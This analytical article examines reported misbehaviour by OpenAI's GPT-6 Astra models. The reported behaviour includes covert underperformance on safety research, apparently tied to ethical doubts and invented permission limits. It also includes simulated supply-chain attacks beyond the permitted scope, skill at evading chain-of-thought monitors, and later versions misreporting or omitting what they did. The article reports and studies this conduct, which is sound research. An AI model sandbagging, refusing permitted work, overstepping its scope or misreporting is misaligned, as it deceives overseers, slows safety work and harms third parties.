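The complaints could mean that Astra was reacting to safety research, or only that those tasks were harder. To find out which, OpenAI built pairs of programming tasks with technically identical code. It changed only the comments, documentation and names of variables and functions, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research into making models more capable. It then scored Astra's work against a checklist that Astra couldn't see.

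Astra completed about 10 per cent of the checklist under the safety label and 16 per cent under the capabilities label. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, scored about the same under both labels, so the safety version was probably not much harder to understand.

OpenAI then excluded more and more of the runs to see what accounted for the difference.

| Runs included | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
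| All runs | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without written decisions to conceal the withholding of help | 4.7 |
| Also without any expression of ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Most of the gap came from runs in which Astra neither refused nor wrote that it would hold back. The gap almost disappeared only when OpenAI removed every run whose chain of thought contained even a brief ethical doubt. This links the doubts to the poor work but doesn't prove that they caused it. Astra might have expressed doubts mostly on tasks where it would have done badly anyway, and a model with the goal of making the research fail might also have written a doubt as an excuse.

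OpenAI also examined its employees' everyday use of Astra in Codex.

| Astra's behaviour | Safety and alignment requests | Capabilities requests |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed ethical doubt in its reasoning | 7.9% | 2.9% |
| Refused openly | 1.63% | 0.56% |
| Wrote that it would withhold help without telling the user | 0.25% | 0.11% |

Astra seems to have had doubts more often about safety research than about capabilities research, but to have reacted to a doubt in much the same way in both fields. If all its refusals and decisions to withhold help came from runs in which it expressed a doubt, it refused in 21 per cent of the doubtful safety runs (1.63 ÷ 7.9) and 19 per cent of the doubtful capabilities runs. It decided to withhold help silently in 3.2 and 3.8 per cent of them, respectively. A model trying to obstruct safety research should have withheld help more readily in the safety runs.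 However, the comparison covers only decisions that Astra wrote down, and the matched tasks suggest that it usually did not write down such decisions.

### Sabotage, scruples or a mistaken rule

At least three explanations fit the basic result. Astra may want safety research to fail, perhaps so that later models face fewer constraints. It may have ethical doubts about tasks that look dangerous, such as writing attacks on a monitor, and hold back without refusing. Or it may wrongly believe that it lacks permission to do them. These explanations lead to different predictions about how Astra will behave when the task or instructions change.

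| Change | Wants the research to fail | Has ethical doubts | Believes it lacks permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tells it to be careful | Little change, or a smaller gap if it fears detection | Larger gap | Larger gap if it then assumes more restrictions |
| Safety task that looks harmless | Still holds back | Works normally | Works normally |
| Capabilities task that looks dangerous | Works normally | Holds back | Holds back if it assumes a restriction |
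| User confirms that the task is authorised | Still holds back | Holds back if it still expects harm | Works normally |
| User says that an open refusal is welcome | Still conceals it | Refuses openly | Reports the supposed restriction |

OpenAI tried the first change, adding an instruction to be careful, and the gap grew by 50 per cent, which would take it from six points to about nine. If Astra had only become slower or more thorough, its work should have worsened about equally under both labels. The larger gap fits ethical doubt best, but it doesn't rule out sabotage, because the instruction also gives a saboteur a better excuse.

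The evidence about tasks that look harmless is weaker. The examples OpenAI published mostly involve material that a cautious model might avoid. The Russian business magazine Инк lists jailbreak data (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and a source describing violence, which Astra left out of a safety evaluation. These examples support ethical doubt as an explanation, though OpenAI selected them because something had gone wrong.

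One user's experience suggests the opposite. An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI could cause human extinction, makes videos with Astra and posts as keltan. Keltan said that Astra put subtle mistakes into videos for MIRI but not into work for a youth arts charity. A video about extinction risk isn't dangerous, so ethical doubt doesn't easily explain the difference. But keltan disliked OpenAI and had no matched tasks to compare. This is the kind of anecdote that Summerfield and colleagues warned about, and OpenAI's paired code is the kind of control they asked for.

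The last two changes in the table would be the most useful because they could distinguish a scruple from a mistaken rule. Anyone with access to the model could try them by adding one sentence to the matched tasks.

### Looking for a cause in training

The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. This shows when the behaviour appeared but doesn't distinguish between the explanations, since training could have produced a hostile goal, excessive caution or a false belief about the rules.

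OpenAI found a more specific clue in one of the graders, the automated systems that score a model's answers during this training. In some tests, the grader scored covert underperformance higher than open refusal or full help. A model trained with this grader could learn to hide its reluctance without planning to deceive researchers. This would explain why Astra kept quiet about its doubts, but not why it had so many more doubts about safety research. OpenAI could not establish that the grader was responsible.

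A second clue came from a set of example answers that OpenAI used for supervised fine-tuning. Models trained on these answers more often invented limits on their permissions and stopped work on safety grounds. Further experiments did not show that this data could explain Astra's behaviour on its own. When OpenAI took the finished Astra and subtracted the weight changes this data had caused, Astra did more of the work under the safety label, and the gap disappeared.

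That makes the data a likely cause, but subtracting a change from a finished model is not the same as training without it. The subtraction may also have weakened caution that came from other sources, so OpenAI considers the cause unsettled. Still, a developer that had run the matched tasks throughout training could have seen the gap growing before its researchers lost days to it.

### What the researchers and their critics made of it

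OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. It searched many of Astra's chains of thought and found no evidence that Astra was trying to conceal its abilities, influence decisions about its deployment or strategically obstruct safety research. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra may have had motives it didn't write down.

As with Anthropic's audits, finding nothing is reassuring only if a sabotaging model would probably have left evidence. Suppose an observer puts the probability of sabotage at 10 per cent before looking. If a sabotaging model would leave a written trace 90 per cent of the time, finding none lowers the probability to 1.1 per cent. If it would leave one only 30 per cent of the time, the probability is still 7.2 per cent.

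Astra may be closer to the second case than earlier models were. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, OpenAI measured how often models could change their written reasoning on instruction. For reasoning of about a thousand tokens (words or parts of words), Astra succeeded in 60.9 per cent of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent. Astra also sometimes wrote much less when OpenAI told it that someone was monitoring its reasoning. OpenAI stressed that most evidence that Astra could evade monitors came from tests in which researchers told it to. But OpenAI also wrote in Astra's system card, quoted by Transformer, that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

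Mowshowitz collected reactions to the November report. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, suggested Astra finds some tasks "sketchy" but doesn't want to refuse them outright. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon said the model was uncomfortable with tasks such as training other models to jailbreak, and that its motive didn't seem malicious. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, similarly thought safety research resembles the requests models have learned to refuse, but not closely enough to make them refuse it.

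Neel Nanda replied that an aligned Astra would say that it didn't want to help. This objection holds even if the ethical doubts are sincere, because the researcher still gets misleading results. Nate Soares of MIRI argued more broadly that a surprise like this shows that developers don't understand their models well enough to let them start improving themselves. Like Nanda's objection, his argument doesn't depend on Astra being hostile.

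The problem was only partly a surprise, since AISI had already worked with Anthropic to test whether Claude models sabotage safety research. But OpenAI researchers noticed it because their own projects stalled, and the company's monitors did not flag it as misalignment.

Mowshowitz considers differential sabotage of safety research perhaps the most fundamental kind of misalignment, since a misaligned model could use it to ensure that its successor is misaligned too. The evidence so far favours a less sinister motive, but Williams pointed out that covert underperformance can slow safety research whatever the motive. The motive matters more for predicting where Astra will hold back next. A developer should check its work on biology or weapons policy if it has ethical doubts, and should also check tasks that look innocent if it wants safety research to fail.

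### Stating the permitted scope

AISI tested Astra for a different failure, attacking targets outside its task. It placed models in simulated cybersecurity exercises and recorded whether they carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. The models could not access any real systems. Financial Express reports that Astra completed a full simulated attack in 29.2 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent. In a smaller set of tests, GPT-5.5 never did so.

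An agent may exceed its scope because it is mistaken about what it may do, or because it knows it lacks permission and goes ahead anyway. Suppose a prompt lists three networks that an agent may attack and omits a fourth system, which belongs to an outside company. Two agents attack the fourth system, one because it thinks that anything not forbidden is allowed, and the other because it wants to finish the task even though it knows it has no permission. If the evaluators now add that anything not on the list is out of scope, the first agent will probably stop, while the second will probably continue because it already knew this.

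Incomplete lists occur in real tests too. According to OpenAI, the prompt in an earlier AISI exercise involving GPT-5.6 Sol named the networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they were not. AISI also gave the agents live internet access, so they could reach many real systems that were on neither list.

When the evaluators added a sentence telling Astra that anything not specifically listed was out of scope, its attacks became substantially less common. That is hard to explain if Astra simply ignores limits. But not every attack the sentence prevented necessarily came from a mistaken belief about the scope, since AISI found that Astra had often recognised the scope in its reasoning before going beyond it. In those runs, the sentence may have made the limit seem more important or punishment seem more likely.

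Evaluators could check this by asking the model, in a separate copy of the original exercise, whether the fourth system was in scope. If it reliably answers no but attacks that system anyway, better information won't solve the problem. Nor will it if the model still attacks after the evaluators have stated the limit. The model may have lost track of the instruction, but it can't have taken the lack of a stated limit as permission.

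AISI's results also conflict with OpenAI's own. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra* reports a test in which OpenAI recreated conditions from the Hugging Face incident and ran the models without their usual safeguards.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test: exceeded its permission | 48% | 0% |
| AISI's test: completed a simulated supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

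Someone who had seen only the first test might have inferred that Astra cares about staying within its authorised scope, and would then have predicted the wrong order in the second. The order may have differed because OpenAI had strengthened its alignment training after the incident, and Astra learned to avoid that kind of trespass without learning the general rule. Astra may also have recognised OpenAI's test, since OpenAI acknowledges evaluation awareness as a limitation in the system card.

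Some of the difference may also reflect ability. AISI counted completed attacks, and Astra is much better than Sol at exploiting software weaknesses, so Sol may have attempted as many attacks but failed at most of them.

### Releasing Astra with restrictions

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two weeks after its staff noticed the underperformance and before AISI published its results. The restrictions followed from a finding about cyber capability. OpenAI had announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework for dangerous abilities. It later concluded that Astra had reached that level.

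OpenAI identified the risks that someone could misuse such a model and that it could take harmful actions nobody had authorised. OpenAI restricted access to the most advanced cyber functions and added security checks, which it warned could interrupt legitimate work. At first only a limited set of customers could use the model, but the company released it more widely within days, as Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*.

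To decide on the restrictions against misuse, OpenAI needed to know what Astra could do and who might ask it to do those things, but it didn't need any view of Astra's goals.

OpenAI relied on measured behaviour to predict unauthorised actions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as Sol. That result supports a forecast for similar tasks, but releasing Astra to many kinds of customer also required assuming that it would respect limits in situations unlike those tasks. OpenAI called Astra better aligned and described alignment as its primary defence, with monitoring as a second layer. In effect, this was a claim about the model's goals in the as-if sense, and AISI's results suggest that OpenAI had less reason to be confident in it than its own tests implied.

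On the day of the release, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment, and that OpenAI's methods might not remain sufficient.

### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for telling users what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes failed to disclose its actions accurately. It also continued working without asking for permission. *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (Digital Trends) reports that it sometimes used external tools or services even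 when this could be unsafe.

The developer could make this decision from measured behaviour alone. A model that misreports its actions too often fails the test whether it is protecting itself, trying to please the user or writing careless summaries. A bad result can be enough to withhold a model even if nobody can explain it, but a good result is seldom enough to release one, because the developer still has to assume that the good behaviour will continue outside the test.

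OpenAI does need to explain the model's behaviour to repair it. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI will keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the root cause and reward the correct behaviour in training. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", stopping before a task is complete, but Jain said that balancing persistence against staying within scope was difficult. If the model exceeded its scope because it was determined to finish, further training against laziness could bring the problem back. If it misunderstood what users had authorised, clearer permissions might help without making it less persistent.

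News of the cancellation came three days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent in training had got past its network restrictions. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that this agent ran on a different model, so the incident was not evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra.

### The successor

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026), less than two weeks after the report on covert underperformance. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the model as better and cheaper for demanding professional work.

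Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the GPT-6.2 system card, which reports more mixed results. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of evaluation awareness and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. OpenAI released the model and says it increased its monitoring.

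Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because its tests become more misleading as models recognise them more often. That would follow if models behave better when they recognise a test, though recognising one can also make them behave worse.

The omissions are harder to dismiss, because OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly for misreporting its work to users, then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was worse than GPT-6 Astra at a related kind of honesty. The two decisions may still be consistent, since GPT-6.1 Astra also exceeded its scope and its misreporting may have been more serious. But a customer who leaves GPT-6.2 Astra to work alone will often learn about obstacles only from its report, and a report that omits them looks much like one from a task that went smoothly.
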